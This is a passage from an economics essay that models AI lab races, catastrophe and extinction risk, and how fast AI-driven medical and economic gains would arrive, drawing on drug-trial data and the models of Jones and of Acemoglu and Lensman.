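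The two kinds of lab also respond in opposite ways when a rival speeds up. The profit-only lab speeds up too, because it has a prize to lose. With these numbers, the caring lab slows down if its θ is above about 0.045. An observer could therefore tell the motives apart without relying on what anyone writes. For example, a caring lab with θ = 0.2 and a profit-only lab chasing the larger prize of 2.2 would both run at 0.31. If a rival's rate jumped to 1, the caring lab would drop to 0.25 and the profit-only lab would rise to 0.38.

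One lab's speed matters to users only if it changes when the first lab succeeds. In the two-lab race, Lab A's concern for users brings that date forward by almost a year and a half. In the same race with five labs, the expected wait is about 1.12 years if all five want only profit. If one of them also cares about users, with θ = 0.2, it spends more than twice as much on research each year, and the expected wait falls to 1.01 years, which is about six weeks shorter.

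There are more than two frontier labs, and several seem to be close together, so "We must hurry, because patients are waiting" is a weaker reason for any one of them than it sounds. It is a much better reason for a lab that is far ahead of the others.

### Counting the harm too

The model so far includes the benefits S but not the harm that the same system may do to people. Let D be the expected harm to others when somebody succeeds, in the same units as S. Let φ, the harm weight, be how much a lab counts a dollar of harm to others relative to a dollar of its own profit. If the harm comes whichever lab wins, θS becomes θS − φD everywhere in the model.

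With D = 30 and both weights at 0.2, the expected wait is 2.3 years. If the labs ignore the harm (φ = 0), it is 1.6 years, as before. If they keep θ at 0.2 but raise φ to about 0.29, it returns to 3.4 years, the same as if they wanted only profit. The bias towards speed therefore comes from counting the benefits to other people more than the harms, not from caring about other people in itself.

Lambertini and Tampieri (2015), in *Incentives, performance and desirability of socially responsible firms in a Cournot oligopoly*, found similar opposing effects in an ordinary market. Concern about pollution makes their socially responsible firm produce less, while concern for consumers makes it produce more. In a large enough market, the second effect is stronger.

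A lab could easily end up with φ below θ even if nobody there is callous. Users who benefit from a product pay for it and say how much they like it, while the people it harms are often not customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this a market failure and gives the example of AI-generated intimate images made without the subject's consent, where the cost of developing the system doesn't reflect the harm to the victim. The report adds that a company that delays a release to do more testing can lose customers to a less careful competitor.

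Labs that count benefits more than harms don't always go too fast, because without any harm, labs would go too slowly. Labs with θ = 0.2 and φ = 0 move faster than the imaginary planner would choose only when D is above about 34, or roughly three quarters of S. Labs that want only profit go too fast when D is above about 42, so between those two values only the labs that value users' gains but ignore harms are too fast.

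At higher levels of harm, labs can race to build something that none of them wants to exist. Suppose D is 50 and both weights are 0.2. Each lab then counts success as a net loss of 1.2 to other people, which is more than the prize of 1, so even the winner would rather nobody had built the system. If neither lab is working on it, neither has a reason to start. But if a lab expects its rival to work hard on it, the lab does better by trying for the prize, because the harm will probably come anyway. Each lab then settles at a rate of about 0.084, the expected wait is 5.9 years, and both labs are worse off than if both had stayed out.

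Other models of AI races have the same feature. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed pace. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. They race when the danger is low, and they can hold back without any government making them when it is high. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that when the risk is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops.

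The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh add in a footnote that if firms took any of society's losses into account, they could more easily sustain pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. A higher φ would have that effect. Their analysis doesn't cover a higher θ because it leaves out users' gains.

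### When speed adds to the danger

In the race above, D is the same whether the labs take two years or twenty, so delay only postpones the harm. But waiting could lower the risk if people used the time to make AI safer. In that case, valuing the benefits can make a lab slow down.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, built a model in which speed adds danger. Three labs each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable, during a "takeoff" in which AI does more and more of the research. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower lab has more of it when it reaches a given level of capability. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out what all three have at stake. The labs also compete for a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning it.

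In Gan's analysis, three racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, finish the takeoff in 18 months, and face a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. If one rule set the same pace for all three in their joint interest, the takeoff would last 69 months and the risk would be about 6 percent. To accept one more month of delay, racing labs require 33 times as much added safety as they would under the common rule. Most of this difference comes from competition for the prize, and the rest comes from each lab counting only its own share of the danger it adds.

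These labs' payoffs don't include consumer surplus. Suppose each lab also valued a benefit to users that would arrive with its own model and that a catastrophe would destroy. The prize would then be a smaller part of what the lab stands to lose. If the users' benefit, multiplied by θ, were worth two thirds of the prize, the prize's share of the labs' total stake would fall from 50 percent to 25 percent. Gan, who calculated the 25 percent case for other reasons, found that labs cut capability research from half of their computing power to about 8 percent and that the catastrophe risk drops from 75 to 49 percent.

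So the same concern for users that speeds up labs in the first race slows them down here. In Gan's model, a month's delay loses only 0.25 percent of the benefit, while at racing speed it reduces the danger by far more than that. A lab that wants people to have the cures should therefore accept the delay. If waiting did little to reduce the danger, the same lab should go faster. Two labs with the same θ could disagree completely about speed because they disagree about how much waiting reduces the danger.

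I would not put much weight on the exact percentages. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. If the risk at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, no strength of contest makes them spend that share. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have median risk estimates of 5 to 10 percent, though these aren't specific to a takeoff at full speed, which ought to be more dangerous than average.

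Rivals would also limit what a lab could achieve by slowing down for its users' sake. If one of Gan's three labs almost stops capability research, the others only reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The catastrophe risk falls to 57 percent. That drop is only 27 percent of what a common rule would achieve, though one lab slowing down has more effect here than one lab speeding up had in the five-lab race.

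### When a lab thinks its own product is better

Both labs in the first race make equally good products, so a caring lab is content to see the other one win. Real labs may each believe their own system is better, perhaps because they think it is safer or more widely available. If each lab believes that users would gain 44 from its own system but only 39 from its rival's, then with θ = 0.2 the expected wait falls from 1.6 years to under 1.3.

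An 11 percent difference in quality has this much effect because a lab now believes that if it loses, users lose something too. Its concern for them gives it a reason to beat its rival, and that reason grows stronger as the rival gets faster. Both labs can hold this belief, though they can't both be right. It is also a convenient belief for anyone who wants to win for other reasons.

Lee and Wilde's model also leaves out leads. Doraszelski (2003) explains that in models of this type, what a firm has learned from past research doesn't affect its current efforts. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* objects that such a contest isn't really a race, because no firm can ever pull ahead. Frontier labs, however, do build on their earlier AI models. When leads are possible, a follower may give up unless it has a way to jump past the leader.

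If its only rival gave up, a leader that cared only about profit would slow to a rate of 0.10, an expected wait of ten years. A leader that also cared about users, with θ = 0.2, would instead speed up to 0.40. A follower that cared as much about users but had no chance of finishing first would help them more by giving its findings to the leader than by continuing to race.

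## How much good would arrive sooner if AI capabilities advanced faster?

The loss from delaying AI's benefits is easiest to count in lives. Suppose AI-led medicine will eventually prevent half of the 62 million deaths a year that Bostrom's figure implies. A one-year delay would then mean about 31 million more deaths, and a one-week delay about 600,000.

31 million is 0.38 percent of the roughly 8.2 billion people alive. So a year's delay breaks even, in lives of people now alive, if it lowers the risk of human extinction by 0.38 percentage points, for example from 10 percent to 9.62 percent.

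The result depends mainly on two guesses. Let f be the share of deaths that AI-led medicine eventually prevents, and let g be how many years sooner the medicine arrives if AI capabilities arrive one year sooner. Since about 0.76 percent of people die each year:

break-even cut in extinction risk = 0.76 × f × g percentage points

| Share of deaths prevented (f) | Years gained per year of faster AI (g) | Lives lost through a year's delay | Break-even cut in risk |
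|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 31 million | 0.38 points |
| 0.9 | 1 | 56 million | 0.68 points |
| 0.1 | 1 | 6 million | 0.08 points |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 8 million | 0.09 points |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 1.6 million | 0.02 points |

Amodei's predictions imply a high f. He thinks, for instance, that cancer deaths could fall by 95 percent or more. But preventing a death only postpones it. If a new drug cures an 80-year-old woman's cancer and she dies of a stroke at 90, the drug has given her ten more years. Extinction would take about 40 years from the average person, by Bostrom's rough figure for remaining life expectancy. If each prevented death adds ten years of life, the break-even cut in risk falls to about 0.09 points, a quarter of the first estimate. The break-even cut would be much higher if the same medicine also stopped people from aging.

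Ordinary medicine also improves while people wait. Amodei notes that cancer death rates have dropped by about 2 percent a year for decades, which adds up to 18 percent over ten years. A ten-year delay therefore causes somewhat less than ten times the loss of a one-year delay. If AI has only an even chance of ever delivering the cures, every loss and break-even point in the table halves.

Whether the cures come all at once matters less. If new treatments spread over twenty years and a delay pushes the whole schedule back by one year, the losses still add up to one year of the full benefit, although some of the people who lose out have not been born yet.

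### A drug's path from target to patient

If g is 1, AI arriving a year sooner means cures arrive a year sooner. Whether g is 1 depends on what slows medical progress. To make a new drug, researchers first look for a target, usually a protein that helps cause the disease, and design a molecule that acts on it. They test the molecule on cells and animals, then on people in three phases of clinical trials, and finally ask a regulator to approve it.

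| Stage | What researchers want to know | Usual time | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery, cell and animal tests | Does the molecule act on the target, and is it safe enough to try in people? | 3–6 years | – |
| Phase 1 (20–100 people) | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | About 70% |
| Phase 2 (up to several hundred patients) | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
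| Phase 3 (300–3,000 patients) | Does it work better than the alternatives, and is it safe in a large group? | 1–4 years | 25–30% |

The trial figures come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as listed in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The time for the first stage comes from *AI in Drug Discovery*, a review of AI-assisted drugs and their failures.

Multiplying the three shares gives about 6 percent. *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* reports that 7.9 percent of drugs that enter Phase 1 win approval, after a median of 8.3 years in clinical development and 10 to 15 years overall. For cancer drugs, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports an average of 10.8 years in trials and a less than 5 percent chance of passing all three phases.

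A company therefore has to put about thirteen drugs into trials to get one to patients, and revenue from that drug has to cover the cost of the others. Estimates of the total cost per approved drug range from about $879 million to $2.6 billion. Most of the higher figure comes from trials and failures rather than discovery, as ProMarket points out.

AI could make more drugs succeed or make each drug arrive faster. If AI doubled the share of drugs that pass Phase 2, the same trials would yield about twice as many new medicines, but each would take as long to develop as before.

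Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, four before its first trial and eight in trials. If AI made the pre-trial work ten times faster, the drug would still take 8.4 years. If AI also cut the trials to one year, it would take 1.4 years.

Amodei's forecast that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of biology into 5 to 10 depends heavily on fast trials, even if he is right that AI will make discoveries at ten times the present rate. He expects researchers to need "a few tries" at each problem. In a decade, they can make seven tries if each takes 1.4 years, but only one if each takes 8.4 years, and they have to start it within the first year and a half.

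### Would better drugs make trials faster?

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei names five limits on what intelligence can achieve: slow experiments, poor data, the complexity of living things, the laws of physics, and people. As an example of the last, he thinks rules or misplaced fears have held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators.

Amodei expects AI to find ways around most of these limits over time, for example by inventing cell experiments that replace animal ones. He argues that much of the slowness of trials comes from testing drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge studies to tell whether it is worth taking. The mRNA vaccines for COVID worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months, though he thinks two would arguably have been enough. For drugs that good,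 he expects the whole process to take about a year.

The statistics partly support him. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well can be tested on about a quarter as many patients.

By June 2026, Amodei was less willing to rely on better drugs alone. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that a drug candidate typically takes 7 to 8 years to get through the US or European regulatory pipeline. He blames this partly on regulators' pessimistic assumptions that candidates will fail often and have serious safety problems even when they work. He predicts that AI will send many more candidates into this pipeline and "jam or overload" it unless governments reform it.

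Amodei wants regulatory agencies to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI simulation or analysis in place of slow experiments. AI might predict whether a drug is toxic without companies having to test it on several species of animals. It might also find the right dose sooner, so that trials need fewer groups of patients. He wants more use of synthetic control arms, which replace some of the patients on placebo with simulated patients or past records. He also asks for more radical and flexible routes to approval for treatments that unexpectedly work very well.

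In the same essay, Amodei calls for much stricter rules on AI itself. He wants governments to be able to block frontier models that fail safety tests, much as they can ground unsafe airplanes. For drugs and other products of AI, he worries more that regulators will slow progress than that they will miss important dangers. The two views are consistent, and together they describe a way to get cures sooner without building more capable AI faster.

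Amodei speculated in an interview that clinical trials would shrink to one year once AI designed the drugs. Ruxandra Teslo, who co-founded the Clinical Trial Abundance project, agrees that trials need reform but thinks he expects too much from better drugs. She argues in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that he confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Recruiting 1,000 patients at ten hospitals takes time even if everyone is confident that the drug works, and side effects take time to appear.

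Her best example is osteoporosis, which weakens the bones, mostly in older women. Researchers can already predict fairly well which osteoporosis drugs will work, because rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after menopause. As a result, 83.7 percent of Phase 3 trials for the disease succeed, compared with an average of 57.8 percent. (Her average is about twice the FDA's figure in the table. Combined with the table's shares for the first two phases, the FDA's figure implies that about 6 percent of drugs get through all three, and hers implies about 13 percent. The 7.9 percent approval rate above lies between them.) Yet only two osteoporosis candidates remain in late-stage trials, which suggests that good predictions aren't enough to make companies rush to develop these drugs.

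Teslo argues that expensive trials discourage investment in osteoporosis drugs. Fractures are rare even among people at high risk, so researchers have to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion. The availability of cheap older drugs probably discourages investors too. But cancer research shows a similar pattern. For blood cancers, the FDA usually accepts surrogate endpoints, which are early biological signs that predict whether patients will live longer or feel better. Teslo cites a 2015 study in which these cancers attracted 112 percent more private research money than solid tumors, where the FDA accepts such signs only about half the time. The study also estimated that bringing a treatment to market one year sooner raises investment in it by 7 to 23 percent.

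She adds that AI can't learn to predict human trials without data from human trials. Most drug-discovery models learn from data on cells and animals, which often doesn't predict what happens in people. Improving them requires results from many small early trials, so slow trials also slow the AI's progress. She recommends copying Australia, where most early trials can start once an ethics committee approves them and the regulator has received notice. Industry leaders told her informally that trial sites there can start dosing patients about twice as fast as sites in the United States.

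Amodei has a good reply to part of Teslo's argument, which describes what happens when AI improves the drugs and everything else stays the same. The AI Amodei has in mind would also run experiments, invent measuring tools and find surrogate endpoints. Better drugs could also change the politics of drug approval. Researchers needed 12 years to get bone density accepted as an endpoint for osteoporosis trials, according to Teslo, but regulators approved the COVID vaccines in months because so many people wanted them. A drug that obviously stopped Alzheimer's disease would create similar pressure.

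Still, COVID vaccines were unusually quick to test, because infections were common and people fell ill within weeks. Many of the 62 million deaths come from illnesses that develop over decades, such as heart disease and dementia. Amodei's one-year trial is plausible for an infection or a fast-growing cancer, but a one-year trial of a drug that prevents heart attacks in healthy 50-year-olds would require a surrogate endpoint that doctors and regulators trust.

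### How AI-designed drugs have done in trials

As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI. But dozens have entered trials, and their early results fit Teslo's account better than Amodei's.

Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group published the most widely cited count of how AI-generated molecules fare in clinical trials in 2024. *Redefining drug discovery* reports that 21 of 24 had passed Phase 1 by the end of 2023, compared with a historical rate of 40 to 65 percent. Even if the true rate were 65 percent, a result that good would happen by chance just over 1 percent of the time. In Phase 2, about 40 percent passed, which is no better than usual, and the sample was even smaller.

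The usual explanation is that Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, while Phase 2 tests the idea behind it. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* concludes that AI is good at producing molecules that behave well in the body but can't yet predict whether acting on a given target will help patients. Even the Phase 1 advantage may not be entirely due to AI. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* summarizes Bender and colleagues' point that most AI programs work on well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely anyway.

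One exception is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, an often fatal disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to find the drug's target, the protein TNIK, and to design the molecule. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that getting from the target to a candidate ready for preclinical testing took about 18 months. The industry usually takes 3 to 5 years to do this. The paper also reports a Phase 1 trial in 78 healthy people.

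*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reported the next trial, which had 71 patients and lasted 12 weeks. Patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 milliliters more air than before, according to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*. An improvement of about 80 milliliters is enough to matter to a patient. This is encouraging, but the trial split its 71 patients among several groups, so each group was small. The investigators asked for longer trials in larger and more varied groups of patients, according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*.

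Insilico gave the first Phase 3 patient a dose on September 9, 2026, fifteen months after that paper appeared and almost as long as the design work took. City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026) reports that the new trial will treat 320 patients for a year each at 47 Chinese sites and should run until the end of 2029. The lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, expects approval to take three to four years from the start of Phase 3 if things go well (Insilico Medicine, 2026). AI saved perhaps two or three years at the beginning of this drug's development, but trials take up most of the remaining time.

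Zasocitinib, a daily pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is closest to approval. The Japanese company Takeda tested it in two Phase 3 trials with 693 and 1,108 participants. After 16 weeks, about 70 percent of those who took it had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 11 to 13 percent on a placebo and 30 to 32 percent on apremilast, an older pill. BioSpace's *Takeda's AI-designed pill bests BMS' Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* reports that in another trial, zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of over 35 percent of patients, more than 2.5 times the rate for its approved rival Sotyktu. Takeda expects the FDA to decide in the first quarter of 2027.

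This is a very good drug, but it is weaker evidence for AI-led cures than it looks. AIAIAI.FYI notes that people dispute whether AI "discovered" it, since Nimbus, the company behind it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. The drug's target was also familiar, because an earlier drug, Sotyktu, acts on the same protein, and the disease it treats, psoriasis, is rarely fatal.

The trials also show why a large effect doesn't always lead to a small trial. When 70 percent of patients improve on a drug and 12 percent improve on a placebo, a few dozen patients are enough to show that the drug works. Takeda studied nearly 3,000 because it also wanted to compare its drug with an existing one and collect evidence on safety. A company has to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one patient in a thousand. Better drug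 design could make such side effects rarer, but regulators would need a great deal of trust in AI's predictions before they stopped looking for them.

Other AI-assisted drugs have failed. BenevolentAI's lead drug missed its goals in 2023, and Schrödinger stopped testing a cancer drug in August 2025 after two treatment-related deaths, according to IntuitionLabs. Companies also present early results favorably. In October 2026, Insilico Medicine announced that tumors had shrunk in 40 percent of mesothelioma patients, or two of five, on the highest dose of a new cancer drug. Across all doses from 30 to 130 milligrams, tumors shrank in four of 22 patients.

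The company's chief scientific officer, Ren Feng, is more careful, and told City News Service that AI-developed drugs have not yet shown a higher clinical success rate, mainly because too few have finished late-stage trials. Michael Levitt, who shared the 2013 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, gave a deeper reason at the same Shanghai event. Scientists have good computer models of atoms and proteins, he said, but not of patients.

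None of this tests Amodei's forecast of fast cures, which is about what millions of copies of an AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners could do. Researchers designed rentosertib and zasocitinib before 2024 with much narrower tools. The forecast therefore has very little clinical evidence behind it so far.

Surrogate endpoints for aging could make a bigger difference than any single drug, because a trial that waits for people to die of old age takes decades. A 2026 Nature Biotechnology paper applied six "aging clocks", models that estimate a person's biological age, to blood proteins from 42 patients in the rentosertib trial. All six gave lower ages after treatment, according to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico's AI-Driven IPF Candidate Rentosertib Shows Potential for Biological Age Reversal* (2026). But the treatment lasted only 12 weeks, the patients had a lung disease that the drug may have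 relieved, and nobody has shown that a lower reading leads to a longer life, which could itself take many years to find out.

### The disputed enzyme discovery

On September 23, 2026, Anthropic's biology lab announced that its model Claude had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Amodei, whose forecast depends on new tools like CRISPR, wrote that the system might be a new way to edit genes.

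Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to search a huge database for interesting examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 AI agents worked for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them down to the 20 most promising. One agent found a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. Anthropic says this type of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

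Nobody knows yet what the system does. Anthropic hasn't shown that the system edits genes, and the work hasn't been peer reviewed. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results interesting but preliminary. Feng Zhang of MIT, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, called them "genuinely intriguing" in Anthropic's own news release.

Then Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had been studying the same system for four years and had found the key pattern more than a year earlier. The team hadn't published its findings, but had shared them with Claude while using it to write code and draft papers. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Mestre worries Anthropic trained later models on this material. Anthropic replied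 that it does not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biologists have no access to them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work.

If Anthropic is right, Claude independently found in less than a day something that specialists also considered worth years of study. That would support Amodei's view that AI can greatly speed up the search for new tools. But if Mestre is right about his dates, his team already had the finding, so Claude brought it forward only by the time they would have taken to publish. Either way, the search is a small part of the work. Scientists still have to discover what the enzyme does, turn it into a tool if they can, use the tool to make a treatment, and then begin trials.

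### What a year of faster AI would bring forward

The second premise, that gains come sooner if capabilities advance sooner, can hold even if trials are slow, because a trial of fixed length that starts a year earlier also ends a year earlier. But anything that runs on its own schedule makes g smaller. Suppose a drug against frailty needs a three-year trial with a surrogate endpoint, and regulators will not accept that endpoint before 2034. Patients then get the drug in 2037 whether AI designs it in 2029 or 2030, so the extra year of AI progress doesn't help them. Waiting for new laws, new hospitals or long studies of how people age could have the same effect. If more capable AI speeds these up too, as Amodei expects, g moves back towards 1. Teslo thinks AI can help to find endpoints but that institutions will probably remain the obstacle.

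Her osteoporosis example concerns f instead. If nobody will pay $1 billion for a trial, the drug never arrives, no matter how early AI could have designed it.

The arithmetic of delay is also a strong argument for faster drug trials. Shortening trials by a year would bring AI-designed drugs to patients a year sooner, just as a year's faster progress in AI would. Cutting trials from eight years to five would be worth as much as three extra years of AI progress, or about 93 million lives if f is one half. Shorter trials would let some useless or harmful drugs through, but they would add no extinction risk, and they would help patients even if powerful AI arrived much later than Amodei thinks.

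Teslo says existing AI tools already help drug companies draft submissions, choose trial sites and match patients to trials, though only slightly. But a stronger model released in 2027 would do little for drugs already in trials, and at the present pace, the first drugs it designed would reach patients around 2035.

Some deaths have little to do with a lack of new drugs. Tuberculosis still kills more than a million people a year, although antibiotics can usually cure it. Amodei argues that medicines generally get used once they are developed, which is true compared with nuclear power or supersonic flight. But he also says that eliminating infectious disease everywhere will depend on poverty and inequality.

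Nobody has measured how much of the gain depends on each of these things. Suppose, for illustration, that f is one half, and that a third of the lives depend on getting existing treatments to more people, a third on drugs that today's models can already help to design, and a third on more capable models. A year's delay in capabilities would then lose about 10 million lives instead of 31 million, and it would save as many lives in expectation if it lowered extinction risk by 0.13 percentage points.

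More capable models would probably help most with diseases that scientists don't understand, such as Alzheimer's, because faster trials are of little use when there is nothing good to test. Amodei thinks that better measuring tools will reveal what causes Alzheimer's and that fairly simple treatments may then prevent it. He also warns that existing damage may be very hard to reverse. If so, getting a preventive treatment sooner would most help people who would otherwise develop the disease in the meantime, and many people who already have it would gain much less.

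## Does the prospect of abundance justify as much risk as the prospect of longer life?

Cures for disease would give people longer lives, but Altman and Zuckerberg mostly promise wealth. Economists who have modeled the tradeoff between AI's benefits and extinction risk generally find that wealth justifies much less risk than longer life does. Another dollar benefits people less as they get richer, while another year of life is still worth having.

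### A tenfold raise, or extinction

US policymakers value saving a life at around $10 million. For a 40-year-old who would live another 40 years, that comes to about $250,000 a year. Average consumption per person in the United States is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years' consumption. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) starts from this ratio.

Suppose an average American is offered a gamble in which everyone dies with probability p, and otherwise everyone's consumption permanently rises tenfold. Her present consumption is 1 unit. On the well-being scale used here, death counts as 0, a year at her present consumption counts as 6, and each 1% increase in consumption adds 0.01.

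The value of the raise depends on relative risk aversion, which measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If it is 1 (economists call this logarithmic utility), an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and if it is 2, a quarter as much.

- With logarithmic utility, well-being at consumption c is 6 + ln c. Ten times the consumption gives 8.30. She should accept if (1 − p) × 8.30 is more than 6, so p can be at most 1 − 6/8.30, or about 28 percent.
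- With relative risk aversion of 2, well-being is 7 − 1/c. Ten times the consumption gives 6.9, so p can be at most 1 − 6/6.9, or about 13 percent.

In the second case, well-being can never exceed 7, however rich she becomes, so even unlimited wealth would justify a risk of only 1 − 6/7, or about 14 percent. If each extra dollar added as much to her well-being as the last, she would accept a 60 percent risk for the tenfold raise.

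Suppose AI instead doubles her remaining life from 40 years to 80 and leaves each year as good as before. Her total well-being goes from 240 to 480, so she should accept up to a 50 percent risk, whatever her risk aversion. If she also gets the tenfold raise, and her risk aversion is 2, her total is 552 and she should accept up to about 56.5 percent, only 6.5 points more than for the longer life alone.

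Poorer people have more to gain from wealth. By the same formula, someone who consumes half as much as the average American should accept a 26 percent risk for a tenfold increase in consumption, compared with 13 percent for the average American. Most of humanity consumes less than half the American average, so 13 percent may be too low for the world as a whole. But the formula is unreliable for the very poor, because it implies that life on less than about $5,700 a year is worse than death, which is plainly false.

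These gambles also compare AI with never having it. A lab deciding how fast to go is usually choosing between AI now and AI somewhat later, and abundance matters more for that choice. With risk aversion of 2, each person who waits a year for the tenfold raise loses 0.9 units of well-being, out of a total of 276 over 40 years at 6.9 units a year. The wait is worthwhile if it lowers extinction risk by more than about 0.33 percentage points. That threshold is close to the 0.38 points from the earlier count of lives, and well above the 0.09 points from assuming that each prevented death adds only ten years.

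### How much risk Jones's planner would take

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, built two models in which a planner decides on society's behalf whether to use AI. In the simpler one, the AI makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year but has a fixed yearly chance of killing everyone. One year's use raises consumption by 10 percent for good. If the yearly risk is 1 percent, the risk to life is equivalent to losing 0.01 × 6, or 6 percent, of consumption, so the planner uses the AI. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the equivalent loss is 12 percent and the planner never uses it.

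With a yearly risk of 1 percent, the planner keeps using AI until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. Under logarithmic utility this takes 40 years, during which consumption grows 55-fold and the total risk of extinction reaches 33 percent. With risk aversion of 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57 percent and the total risk is 4 percent. Jones says that he made up the yearly risks, and the result is very sensitive to them, going from 40 years of use to none.

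In his second model, humanity faces a single risk of extinction, when it adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, for a life expectancy of 100 years. AI either raises growth to 10 percent a year or immediately makes consumption infinite, and it may also halve the death rate. The table shows the highest risk the planner would accept.

| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
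|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Infinite consumption justified a 14 percent risk in the gamble above but only 7.1 percent here, because people in this model would get richer even without AI. Longer life also counts for less than it did in the gamble. Jones discounts the future by 1 percent a year after allowing for births, and the chance of dying adds another 1 percent. Halving the death rate lowers the total from 2 percent to 1.5 percent, which makes a steady stream of well-being worth a third more and, on its own, justifies a 25 percent risk.

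Jones writes that extinction risk and lower mortality are "in the same units". In his slides, Jones (2025) says that each person dies either from cancer or from AI, and only the total risk matters. He acknowledges that many people would disagree because they think a 10 percent chance of human extinction is worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Anyone who counts possible future people has a reason to think so, and would want lower cut-offs for acceptable risk.

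Giving the future more weight has opposite effects in Jones's model, depending on whether AI improves health. With risk aversion of 2 and no medical gains, the cut-off for infinite consumption falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because there is more future to lose. If AI also halves the death rate, the cut-off rises to 91 percent. I would give that last figure little weight, because it comes from dividing by a number close to zero. The combined discount rate is 0.55 percent without AI and 0.05 percent with it, which makes the same yearly well-being worth eleven times as much. Jones also gives a simpler example with no discounting and a fixed number of births. Doubling life expectancy then doubles the population, and a planner who adds up everyone's well-being would accept up to a 50 percent risk.

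### Paying to lower the risk

A society that can afford safety research can try to reduce the risk before accepting it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates that if a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger falls within the next twenty years, that could justify spending 5 percent of GDP a year on reducing it, provided the spending is effective enough.

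In most of the cases Jones models, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight. For comparison, he points out that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

In some of his cases, the figure is far higher. According to *Preventing the Terminator Scenario*, on the investment blog klementoninvesting, it is 5.9 percent of GDP a year if the spending would reduce the risk by a fifth instead of a half, and 29.5 percent if future generations count. But nobody knows how much the spending would reduce the risk, and we can't learn that from these calculations.

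### Waiting to find out

Jones's planner gains no information by waiting, but in Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), waiting reveals whether a technology is dangerous. Each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have a hidden flaw that eventually causes a disaster, and some of the sectors that have adopted it by then can't switch back.

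In their example:

- The chance that the flaw exists is 20 percent. If it does, the disaster comes after 20 years on average.
- Half of the sectors using the new technology when disaster strikes are stuck with it.
- The damage in each affected sector is one to five times what the sector produces.
- The old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 or 3.8 percent. The planner discounts the future by 4 percent a year.

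Each year without a disaster makes the flaw less likely. The chance that a disaster is still to come falls to about 8 percent after 20 such years and about 3 percent after 40. The planner therefore starts with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and adds the others as confidence grows. With 2.6 percent growth, full adoption takes about 40 years.

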